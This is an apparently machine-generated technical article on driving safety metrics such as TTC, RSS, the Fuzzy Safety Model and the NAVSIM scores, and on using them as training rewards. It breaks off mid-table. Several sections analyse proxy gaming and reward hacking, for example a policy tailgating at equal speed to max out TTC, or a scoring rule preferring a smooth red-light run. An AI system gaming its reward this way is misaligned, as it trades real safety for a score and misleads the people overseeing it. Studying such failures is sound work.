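# Using Automated-Driving Safety Metrics as Training Objectives for Learned Driving Policies

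## Safety metrics for automated driving and how a policy is trained on them

A driving policy, or planner, is the part of an automated vehicle that turns the car's observations into a planned path or a command to steer, brake or accelerate. A learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers assess how safely a policy drives using safety metrics, which are numbers computed from recorded or simulated driving that measure how close the car came to a crash or how well it followed a rule of safe driving.

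Most of these metrics were first used to measure driving. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, trace the best-known ones to traffic-conflict research of the 1970s, which aimed to analyse how people drive. Since 2025 many research groups have also used them as training objectives, the quantities that training pushes a policy to increase, because a metric that can be used to grade driving might also be useful for improving it. But the drivers in a traffic study were not trying to score well, whereas training favours any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not it is safe. A policy may therefore learn to score well without driving well, and a metric may no longer separate good driving from bad once nearly every policy passes it.

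### Two cars, five metres apart

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. For one car behind another in the same lane,

TTC = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

and it is infinite when the follower is no faster than the leader, because no collision is then in prospect. Take two cars that both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with 5 m between them. The speeds cancel, TTC is infinite, and on this measure the pair is as safe as two cars a kilometre apart.

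Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gives the opposite verdict. RSS is a set of formulas for the distances a car must keep in order not to cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the company Mobileye. Their rule for following another car starts from a worst case. The leader suddenly brakes at a rate B. The follower needs a response time ρ to react, may even be accelerating at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. With v for the follower's speed and u for the leader's, the shortest safe gap is

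d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

or zero if the sum comes out negative. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it reacts, the next its braking distance, and the last the distance the leader covers while stopping. Let the response time be 1 s, the acceleration 3 m/s², the follower's braking 4 m/s² and the leader's 8 m/s². At 20 m/s the formula gives 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m. The two cars have 5.

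A simple calculation shows which assessment is more accurate. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower holds its speed for the one-second response, the gap shrinks by 4 m. The cars collide about a tenth of a second later, at a closing speed of roughly 8 m/s, and hard braking by the follower barely changes that.

TTC is still a good measure for the narrower task of triggering emergency braking. If the follower had been driving at 25 m/s, TTC would have been one second, and Westhofen and colleagues judge the metric well suited to such cases. They are more doubtful about its use at junctions, where two cars may be on crossing paths but a simple forecast has them reaching the crossing point at slightly different times, which also makes TTC infinite.

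The weakness of RSS is that it relies on assumed parameters. If the follower in the example may assume that the leader never brakes harder than B = 4 m/s², the required gap falls to 37.6 m. If the leader might stop instantly, the gap rises to 87.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a large B covers more possible road situations but makes driving so defensive that traffic no longer flows normally. They want regulators to set the values. Until that happens, a policy trained on an RSS term also reflects someone's choice of B.

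### The Fuzzy Safety Model

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, contains a graded version of the same idea. It requires a system to avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. Simulating a reference driver in the same encounter determines which collisions those are. The Fuzzy Safety Model, listed as "Performance model 2", is one of the regulation's two reference drivers.

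It brakes according to two numbers between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). The proactive one, PFS, concerns the gap a driver ought to keep in case the leader brakes. It rests on two distances, a comfortable one S and a bare minimum U:

S = vτ + v² ÷ 2c − u² ÷ 2B + m

U = vτ + v² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here τ is the reaction time (0.75 s), c is comfortable braking (4 m/s²), b is the follower's hardest braking (6 m/s²), B is the leader's hardest braking (7 m/s²), and m is a margin of 2 m. PFS is 1 when the gap minus the margin is below U, 0 when it is above S, and falls linearly in between. For two cars at 20 m/s, U is 19.8 m and S is 38.4 m, so PFS is 1 at every gap from 2 m to 21.8 m, 0.56 at 30 m, and 0 beyond 40.4 m.

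The critical number, CFS, applies when a collision is already developing. For a follower at steady speed that is closing at a rate Δ, CFS falls from 1 to 0 as the distance grows from Δτ + Δ² ÷ 2b to Δτ + Δ² ÷ 2c. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, these distances are only 5.8 m and 6.9 m. While CFS is 0, the model driver brakes at PFS times the comfortable rate. As CFS rises above 0, braking increases from the comfortable rate towards the maximum.

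In the five-metre example the gap is not closing, so CFS has no effect, but PFS is 1 and the model driver brakes at 4 m/s², even though TTC does not flag the situation. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), a study of drivers in platoons on a closed circuit, used PFS to identify such tailgating, which may be unsafe even when no danger is imminent.

The clipping at 0 and 1 does little harm in the regulation, since a careful driver should brake whether the gap is 5 m or 20 m. It would matter a good deal in a training objective, because a policy that learned to drop back from 5 m to 20 m would score no better.

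### Counting collisions

The first problem with measuring safety by counting crashes is that crashes are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours. Showing that an automated car matches that rate would take some 30 million miles of driving, and showing that it is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion. Any change to the planning software would restart the count. They also prove that if a car has a probability p of an accident in each hour, a test of 1/p hours has at least a 13.5% chance of including no accident.

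Crashes are easy to collect in simulation, but someone then has to decide who was at fault. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple crash count combines crashes the automated car should have avoided with crashes no reasonable driver could have avoided. To separate them, they replay each crash with a reference driver in place of the car. They generated crashes in urban traffic and tried three reference drivers. The Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes, a Japanese driver model 79.7%, and a driver who follows RSS 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none would have avoided 2.2%. They disagree on the remaining 24%, so whether a collision counts as "at-fault" can depend on the choice of reference driver.

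### Composite scores: PDMS and EPDMS

Safety alone is also too little to ask for, because a parked car is very safe. Benchmarks therefore combine safety with progress and comfort. The most common target for training is the score of the NAVSIM benchmark, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. Its name is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), after a rule-based planner that already used the same scoring function to choose its own path. The formula is

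PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) ÷ 12

NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (drivable-area compliance) are gates: terms that multiply the rest, so that failing one cuts the score or sets it to zero. Progress (EP), time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort (C) enter a weighted average. The second version of the benchmark, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe, uses an extended score, EPDMS:

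EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) ÷ 16

The table gives the rule for each term, using the thresholds stated in *CodeWAM* (2026), a paper on a planner tested with both scores.

| Term | Rule | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | gate | gate |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | 1 if the whole car stays on drivable ground, otherwise 0 | gate | gate |
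| Driving-direction compliance (DDC) | travel in an oncoming lane within one second: under 2 m scores 1, from 2 m to under 6 m scores 0.5, 6 m or more scores 0 | none | gate |
| Traffic-light compliance (TLC) | 0 for crossing a red light, otherwise 1 | none | gate |
| Ego progress (EP) | distance along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner manages, from 0 to 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
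| Time-to-collision (TTC) | 0 if TTC drops below a threshold at any step, otherwise 1 | weight 5 | weight 5 |
| Comfort (C), later history comfort (HC) | 0 for breaking limits on acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or turning; HC also covers the join with the car's past motion | weight 2 | weight 2 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | 0 for straying more than 0.5 m from the centre line for 2 s, junctions excepted | none | weight 2 |
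| Extended comfort (EC) | 0 if two successive plans differ too much in acceleration, jerk or turning | none | weight 2 |

Suppose a plan hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps its distance, rides smoothly and covers 80% of the reference progress. Its PDMS is (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.92. Suppose the plan also travels 4 m in the oncoming lane and differs sharply from the plan the policy made half a second earlier. Its PDMS stays at 0.92 because PDMS has no term for either fault. In EPDMS, the weighted part is (4 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 16 = 0.81, and the direction gate halves it to 0.41.

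EPDMS also waives the policy's penalty on a term if the recorded human driver scored zero on it in the same scene, because the human may have had a good reason, such as passing an obstacle. If the human had gone 6 m or more into the oncoming lane, the score of the plan above would return to 0.81.

PDMS gives the same score to some very different plans. A plan that makes no progress but breaks no rule scores 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58, as does one that makes full progress but violates the TTC margin. A car that puts a wheel off the drivable area scores 0, as does one that hits a pedestrian. PDMS also has no traffic-light or stop-sign rule and ignores certain collisions from behind, gaps that its designers acknowledge.

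PDMS is computed for each scene, and a benchmark result is the average over scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the PDMS formula to metrics already averaged over scenes. For TransFuser, a common baseline policy, *NAVSIM* gives averages of 97.7 for collisions, 92.8 for drivable area, 92.8 for TTC, 100 for comfort and 79.2 for progress. Applying the formula to these averages gives 80.1, but the true score is 84.0. Plans that fail one term tend to fail others in the same scene, so applying the formula to averages counts those failures twice.

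### Scoring one plan, or letting the policy drive

A score also depends on how the test runs. In open-loop testing, the policy produces one plan from a recorded moment, and that plan does not affect what it observes next. In closed-loop testing, the policy acts, observes the result, and plans again, so small errors can build up and other road users may react to its actions.

Older open-loop tests measured how far a plan strayed from the human driver's path, so they penalised safe and dangerous deviations of the same size equally. NAVSIM also starts from a recorded moment, but it simulates the outcome of the plan. The policy plans four seconds ahead, a simulated controller follows that plan without consulting the policy again, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) heads its NAVSIM tables "closed-loop metrics",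 while the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop testing with simulation-based metrics. The survey's label fits better because the policy never has to respond to the results of its own plan.

The second version of NAVSIM partly addresses this. It adds artificial camera views, rendered from positions the car could plausibly reach after four seconds. The policy plans once from the real view and once from each artificial one, and the final score is the score of the first plan multiplied by a weighted average of the other plans' scores. The weights fall steeply with distance from where the first plan ended. A view half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at the exact spot, and a view one metre away counts under 1% as much. A policy that drifts therefore has to show at least once that it can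 recover.

Bench2Drive is entirely closed-loop and runs a policy over 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the benchmark's Driving Score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light. One of the benchmark's two protocols also applies a factor of 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Under that protocol, a car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and drives too slowly once scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

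### How a metric enters training

Most learned policies start with imitation learning, which trains the policy to copy recorded human driving. The training data pair each observation with what the human did, and training reduces the average difference between the policy's output and the human's. This produces competent driving but has known weaknesses. Two plans can be equally far from the human path even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason. Recordings of good drivers also contain few recoveries from mistakes, so a policy that has drifted towards the edge of its lane has had little training in how to return. Yang and colleagues describe the field's response as a second stage of training after imitation. Safety metrics are used in this second stage.

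The most direct route is to use the metric as a reward in reinforcement learning (RL). The policy tries out actions, each attempt earns a number, and training strengthens whatever earned more. In symbols, training seeks the policy with the highest value of

average reward − λ × (distance from a reference policy)

The optional second term keeps the policy close to a trusted one, usually the imitation-learned version, and λ sets how closely. Yang and colleagues report that using PDMS or EPDMS directly as the reward is common. A popular method samples a group of plans for one scene and compares each plan's score with the group's average. If four plans score 0.92, 0.92, 0.50 and 0, training reinforces the first two. If all four score 0.92, the policy learns nothing from the comparison, no matter how different the plans are.

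A metric can also supply training labels. Li and colleagues, following earlier planners, start with a fixed set of 8,192 four-second paths and score each one in the NAVSIM simulator for every training scene. Usually, a network then learns to predict these scores from sensor data, and on the road the car takes the path with the highest predicted score. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge worked roughly like this, with an added term for human likeness. Li and colleagues instead train a network to produce paths that would earn a requested score. They found that high-scoring paths tend to come very close to violating the hard constraints. Before they added countermeasures, requesting a higher score made the overall results worse. *DriveDPO* (2025) combines rule-based safety scores with similarity to human driving to label one path as better than another, then trains the policy to prefer the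 better path.

In the remaining route, the metric guides a search at run time and the policy's parameters do not change. The car generates candidate paths, scores them and drives the best. The rule-based planner behind PDMS does this in simulation, where it knows the map and the exact positions of other cars. A real car cannot compute the true score, which depends on what other road users are about to do, so it has to rely on a learned estimate. This estimate can differ from the metric, which is itself an imperfect measure of good driving. *CodeWAM* shows a case in which picking the path with the highest estimated score replaced a sound plan with one that the benchmark penalised for a collision or a TTC violation. The example was chosen for illustration and does not show how often this happens, but the problem is general because comparing more candidates raises the chance of finding one that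 the estimate overrates.

### Proxies, gaming and saturation

All these metrics are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the safe and useful driving people want. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy through behaviour that does not improve, or that harms, what it stands for. It requires no intent. If the reward were TTC alone, a policy could get the maximum reward by matching the leader's speed at a distance of 5 m, and training would not push it to widen the gap. With a composite score, a policy usually exploits a component that is easy to raise. Yang and colleagues caution that the score may then rise while overall driving quality stays the same.

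A metric is saturated when it gives the same or nearly the same value to behaviours that differ in quality. Saturation can come from the formula, as with PFS between 2 m and 21.8 m, or from the test scenes. On unselected driving data, a blind agent that holds its speed and heading gets a PDMS of 79%, against 91% for human drivers. NAVSIM's filtering removed the scenes that this agent could handle, along with those where the recorded human driving scored badly. On the remaining scenes, the agent scored 22% and human drivers 95%. The comfort score still barely distinguishes good driving from bad on these scenes, since the blind agent gets 100 on it.

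Finally, a metric can saturate as policies improve. Of the 21 PDMS results that Yang and colleagues collect for policies with a second training stage, 14 lie between 90.0 and 91.7. Training TransFuser three times from different random starting points gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so many of the differences within that range may be noise.

Training on a metric can fairly be said to have created a new failure if the resulting policy shows some harmful behaviour more often than a similar policy trained without the metric. The most natural comparison is with the imitation-learned policy it started from. A policy that was clumsy at roundabouts both before and after training has not acquired a new failure. The behaviour must be measured by something other than the metric, such as crashes in closed-loop driving or the judgement of human raters, because the metric overlooks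 or rewards it. More tailgating would count as a new failure even if crashes fell and the trade-off was worth making. Showing saturation requires evidence that a metric once separated better policies from worse ones and no longer does, while some independent measure still can. Scores that bunch together because the policies have become equally good are not a failure.

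## Evidence from recorded driving on how well the metrics track danger

A policy trained on a safety metric also learns from the metric's errors, so it helps to know how often the metric is wrong before training begins. Researchers can check this on recorded driving, although a recording shows where the cars went but not how dangerous each moment was. Crashes are the obvious reference, but they are rare, and *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, adds that crash data arrive too late for timely action. Researchers have therefore tested the metrics against the few recorded crashes, against the moment when a crash became unavoidable, and against each other.

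### Warnings before real crashes

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each metric as a warning system. It uses 180 crashes and near-crashes and 129 safe stretches of driving from a study that recorded 100 cars for a year. A metric gives a warning when it first crosses a threshold, and a warning during a safe stretch is a false alarm. The main test counts the false alarms when the threshold is loose enough to catch at least 90% of the crashes and near-crashes.

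Three of the four metrics are formulas applied to the current motion. TTC2D extends TTC to two dimensions, Time Advantage is the time margin between two road users passing the same point, and the Emergency Index is the deceleration needed to stay clear. The fourth, GSSM (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026, *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*), learns how much space drivers normally keep in a given situation and treats unusually small gaps as risky. On average, each metric left between 80% and 84% of the safe stretches free of false alarms, compared with 5% for a random score.

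The results were much worse on crashes from SHRP2, a larger driving study. TTC2D fell to 52%, Time Advantage to 44% and the Emergency Index to 45%, while GSSM did better at 76.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the change of dataset, but the first three metrics are formulas with no trained parameters, so they cannot have overfitted the first dataset. The type of event may matter more, since the first set mixes crashes with near-crashes and the second contains only crashes. Under either explanation, a good result on one set of events does not reliably predict the result on another.

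The same study also trained a small network on pairs of moments labeled by which was more dangerous (for example, the one closer to impact). Using only the sizes, speeds, angles and spacing of the vehicles, the network reached 97% on the first dataset and 86% on SHRP2. The recordings evidently contained more information about an approaching crash than the formulas captured.

Choosing a threshold is a separate problem. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and there is no consensus on which values signal danger, except at the very lowest. The paper describes such measures as reliable for ranking the severity of encounters but not for estimating absolute risk. If so, the TTC term in PDMS uses TTC for the less reliable purpose, because it converts TTC into a pass or a fail.

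### Moments when a crash had become unavoidable

In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) identify danger without labelling it by hand. They replay a trip with the recorded paths of all the other vehicles. At each moment, a solver looks for any combination of steering, braking and accelerating, within the limits of tyre grip, that would let the car avoid a collision. If there is none, a collision is unavoidable, and a useful metric should already have indicated danger.

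The study compared time to collision (TTC) with two more elaborate metrics. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and heading, and computes how hard the car would have to brake or swerve. MPrISM, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, assumes that one other vehicle moves in the most dangerous way possible and that the car responds as well as possible. The data were 5,050 simulated highway trips of 400 m each, in traffic modelled on recorded human driving, and 50 of the trips ended in a crash.

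MPrISM caught the largest share of the dangerous moments, but more of its alarms were false. PCM caught more than TTC at a similar rate of false alarms. Individual cases show why. When another vehicle cut in aggressively, TTC gave no alarm because that vehicle was still in the next lane, and PCM gave none because it assumed the vehicle would carry on as before. During a normal overtake, MPrISM predicted a collision within 0.6 seconds because it assumed the other car would swerve across. All three metrics missed the crash that happened when both cars moved into the same lane. MPrISM missed it because it models each car as a single circle, which fits the real shape badly.

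If used as rewards, these metrics would lead a policy to learn different behaviour. MPrISM would penalise ordinary overtaking, whereas TTC would not penalise a policy for ignoring a car that was about to cut in.

The test is probably too hard on cautious metrics, because it counts every alarm on a crash-free trip as false, even if the trip included a near miss. It is also too easy in one respect, because it assumes that the car perceives other vehicles perfectly. The shorter conference paper by Yan, Feng and colleagues, *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, acknowledges this assumption.

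### Metrics compared with one another

Metrics that measure the same danger should rank situations similarly. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) tested this for 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022, in up to 51 variants, in one of the simplest driving settings, where one car follows another on a straight road. It used two datasets. HighD records ordinary traffic on German highways and contains no collisions, and VICE comes from closed-track tests of seven cars in crash-imminent situations.

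For metrics that output a number, the study checks whether two metrics rank a pair of moments the same way (first safer, second safer, or equal). For metrics that output "safe" or "unsafe", it checks whether the outputs match. Agreement averaged 0.650 on a scale from 0 to 1. For numerical metrics applied moment by moment, it was 0.516 on HighD and 0.663 on VICE. These results cast some doubt on the view that such measures are at least reliable for ranking. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, since TTC ranks all moments without a closing gap as equal, while a distance-based metric still separates them.

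The safe-or-unsafe classifications matched more often, 73.4% of the time on HighD and 92.4% on VICE. The VICE figure is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because metrics that call most moments safe will often agree by chance. Two metrics that each independently flagged a random 5% of moments would agree 90.5% of the time.

The disagreement is easier to see in the results for individual cars. The table shows the collision rate of five of the test cars and the share of moments that four metrics classified as unsafe.

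| Measure | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (×10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| RSS, 0.75 s response time | 5.7% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
| MPrISM | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.08% | 1.2% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 6.0% | 14.2% | 30.2% | 7.5% | 28.6% |
| TTC below 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% |

All four metrics rate Cars 5 and 7 as the worst, and these cars also collided most, so the metrics give some indication of danger. They differ on which of the two is worse. Car 4 never collided, yet its TTC figure is close to Car 7's. Car 6 did collide, yet it has the best RSS figure of the five cars. These metrics therefore rank Car 6 as safer than Car 4.

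The metrics disagree because they make different assumptions about the next few seconds. Weng, Rao and colleagues write many of them as versions of one optimisation problem in their slides for NHTSA, *Modeled Exploration of Proposed Safety Assessment Metrics for ADS*. In TTC, both vehicles carry on as they are. In worst-case metrics, the other vehicle tries to reduce the distance between them while the car tries to increase it. In the most pessimistic version, both try to reduce it. The slides apply several such assumptions to the same scene, a car following a leader that travels at 20 m/s, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe.

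Metrics that share an assumption agree much better. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), every pair of established metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.69 on the nuScenes driving dataset. The paper concludes that any one of the constant-velocity metrics largely covers the others. Its own metric of sideways evasive effort had correlations below 0.15 with TTC and several other established metrics. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) also argues that TTC leaves out a dimension, and defines risk as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. Both papers suggest that a reward made of several constant-velocity metrics contains less independent information than its number of terms implies.

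### FutureRisk: grading drives that end without a collision

A collision label gives the same value to a car that kept a wide margin and to one that avoided a crash by a fraction of a second, so it can't be used to rank a policy's collision-free plans, even when those are most of its plans. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed FutureRisk to grade such drives on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. It scores a drive after the fact, from the paths that all road users actually took over four seconds.

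For each nearby road user, the calculation begins with a required safety time:

required time = reaction time + closing speed ÷ available braking + a margin for uncertainty

With a reaction time of 1 s, a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking of 5 m/s² and no margin, this gives 3 s. A neural network then adjusts the value to the situation, but can at most halve or double it, so here it must stay between 1.5 and 6 s. A second part of the network estimates when a critical event will occur, meaning a collision or a manoeuvre harsher than 95% of those recorded in that type of encounter. The risk is roughly the probability that the critical event comes sooner than the required time. A final learned correction can shift that risk by a limited amount (a risk of 0.5 can move to anything between 0.12 and 0.88). The risks from all road users then combine as

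R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

so two road users with risks of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6. Because extra road users can only raise the total, FutureRisk can fairly compare two drives only if they took place in the same traffic.

The first evaluation used DeepAccident, a collection of simulated accidents with its own collision labels. FutureRisk gave a randomly chosen collision a higher score than a randomly chosen collision-free drive 79.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 68.5% for a two-dimensional TTC, the best existing measure, 56.7% for GSSM and 52.9% for RSS. On Bench2Drive, FutureRisk reached 82.7% without retraining. That dataset has no collision labels, so Luo and colleagues created them with the same geometric test that supplied FutureRisk's training target. GSSM, which did not learn from that test, reached 81.7%. Because the Bench2Drive labels and FutureRisk's training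 target came from the same test, Luo and colleagues base their claims about collisions on DeepAccident.

There is weaker evidence that FutureRisk can rank drives without a collision, which is what it was meant to do. Across 6,630 such drives, its correlation with the harshest evasive manoeuvre was 0.276, compared with 0.363 for RSS. Harsh evasion is also a debatable reference, because a driver who brakes hard may be responding well and one who fails to brake at all gets a low value. FutureRisk did better than RSS on the other reference, a geometric safety margin (0.290 compared with 0.122). But that margin is defined only where the outlines of two vehicles overlapped, so it covers just 286 drives, all of which the dataset labels collision-free.

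In one experiment, removing the training signal for critical events made FutureRisk slightly better at identifying collisions (82.1%), but its correlation with evasive severity dropped to 0.082. A metric chosen as a training objective because it predicts crashes well may therefore be poor at ranking the drives that most policies now produce.

FutureRisk is smoother than the older measures. The researchers took one collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. A TTC score jumped from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 cm apart, while FutureRisk never changed by more than 0.019 in a step. Smoothness helps training because small improvements earn some reward. However, FutureRisk's changes over the full 6 m added up to only 0.19, so a crash and a path with ample clearance received scores that differed little.

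They also compared four planners, on 13 to 15 clips each. FutureRisk and the collision rate ranked the same two planners safest but put the other two in opposite orders, almost entirely because of one clip. In that clip, one planner crashed after 0.6 s and scored 0.962, while the other was 3.4 m from another vehicle and still closing in when the four seconds ended, and scored 0.975. The second car may well have been about to crash, but the sample is too small to show which planner is safer.

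### Criteria for choosing a metric

Westhofen and colleagues start with what a metric will be used for. One use their review lists is as the objective function of a driving system, and it describes eleven properties for matching a metric to its use.

Several criteria for judging a metric are practical: whether it runs in real time, which inputs it needs, which traffic scenarios it covers, whether it suits human or automated drivers, whether research offers target values, and how far ahead and over how many possible futures it predicts. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another entering it, cannot run in real time. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that it is available only after the event is over. A vehicle therefore can't use it to decide when to brake, but training can use it as a reward computed after a simulated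 drive.

The other five concern the quality of the measurement:

- **Output scale.** An optimiser needs values that it can at least put in order.
- **Reliability.** A slight change in danger should change the metric only slightly.
- **Validity.** The metric should come close to the real probability and severity of an accident. Validity usually drops outside the type of scenario the metric was made for.
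- **Sensitivity.** This is the share of critical situations that the metric identifies as critical.
- **Specificity.** This is the share of uncritical situations that it identifies as uncritical.

A pass-or-fail version of TTC is unreliable near its threshold, as the 2 cm jump illustrates. Westhofen and colleagues say their list of what each use requires consists of expert hypotheses that are open to debate. None of the eleven properties covers whether a metric stays valid once a policy is trained to score well on it.

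### Driving that the recordings do not contain

Recorded driving can validate a metric only in the situations that the recorded drivers got into. In HighD, 90.5% of moments had a gap of more than 20 m, and tailgating at equal speed, which TTC does not flag, was rare. TTC could therefore do well on such data and still be a misleading training objective. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, object more generally that predictive metrics rely on assumptions to extend from observed to unobserved driving, and that these assumptions mostly fail in real mixed traffic. They want a safety claim to specify the conditions in which it holds.

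The study by Yan and colleagues comes closest to testing the metrics on a trained policy, because its simulated car had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. But the car was trained for safety and mobility, and the study did not examine what happens when a policy is trained on the metric being tested.

A correlation can also stop holding because training changes behaviour. *Simulating the Unseen* states that correlation helps to set priorities, but designing an intervention requires knowing the causes. For example, hard braking may be more common on dangerous roads because drivers there meet sudden hazards. A policy penalised for hard braking could improve its score by braking too gently for those hazards, and would then crash more often.

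Conversely, a rule that predicts crashes badly because it flags many harmless moments may still make a car that obeys it very safe. RSS was barely better than guessing at identifying the collisions in DeepAccident, yet the RSS driver in the crash replays by Xiao and colleagues would have avoided nearly all the crashes.

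## Theory of optimising an imperfect metric

Reinforcement learning researchers have proved theorems about how training a policy to score well on an imperfect metric, or proxy, can go wrong. They usually call this failure reward hacking, which means the same as proxy gaming. The theorems compare a policy's average score on the proxy with its average true reward, an imagined score that captures everything people want from a drive. Nobody can write down the true reward for driving, but the theorems still show how closely the two must agree before training on the proxy is safe.

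### Proxies that no amount of training can exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that B scores higher than A on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

PDMS is easily hackable in this sense. Suppose one plan stops jerkily at a red light and another runs the light smoothly without hitting anything. If both make the same progress, the first scores 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 because it fails the comfort term, and the second scores 1.

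A proxy can omit things and still be unhackable, as Skalse and colleagues show with a robot that can clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that counts only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. Roughly, everything the proxy omits must matter less in total than any single thing it includes. PDMS fails this test because it includes comfort but omits red lights, which matter more.

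The main theorem is much stricter. It covers any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction, such as the set of all policies that choose actions with some randomness. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks its policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

Both rewards are averages, so a random mixture of two policies scores the weighted average of their scores. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst, and a weighted coin picks one of these two to drive each trip. Consider a third policy whose true reward equals that of a coin that picks the best policy 30% of the time, but whose proxy score equals that of a coin that picks it 50% of the time. A coin that picks the best policy 40% of the time has a higher true reward than the third policy but a lower proxy score. To exclude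 all such cases, the proxy has to place every policy at the same point between worst and best as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to policies that react only to the present situation and cannot remember a coin toss. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies alone, so a designer can't avoid it by assuming that training will steer clear of the bad ones.

A pass-or-fail metric can rank two policies in the wrong order even though it never scores a worse gap above a better one. Suppose gaps of 20 m or more score 1, shorter gaps score 0, and the true rewards for gaps of 19, 21 and 60 m are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90. A policy that always keeps 21 m averages 1 on the metric and 0.35 in true reward. A policy that keeps 19 m in half the scenes and 60 m in the other half averages 0.5 on the metric and 0.60 in true reward.

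For a finite list of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists. This theorem is of little use for planners that choose from 8,192 fixed paths, because RL gives each path a probability, which makes the set of possible policies infinite. Even for a finite list, the theorem does not show that PDMS is such a proxy.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that training would never reach and differences too small to matter. Almost every driving metric is hackable by this standard, so calling a metric hackable doesn't distinguish dangerous objectives from tolerable ones.

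### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no question with a degree of mismatch between a proxy and the true reward. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later moments counting for less. This list is a point in a high-dimensional space. A policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space, and policies further along it earn more. The mismatch is the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, measured only within the directions in which policies can vary. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

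The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, because no policy can combine a very high speed with a very large gap to the car ahead. A two-dimensional example shows why the flat sides matter. Let x be speed and y the gap, in arbitrary units, with neither below 0 and x + y at most 10. The proxy is x, and the true reward is 0.6x + 0.8y, at an angle of 53° to the proxy.

| Stage of training | Speed x | Gap y | Proxy | True reward |
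|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Reaches the limit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.0 |
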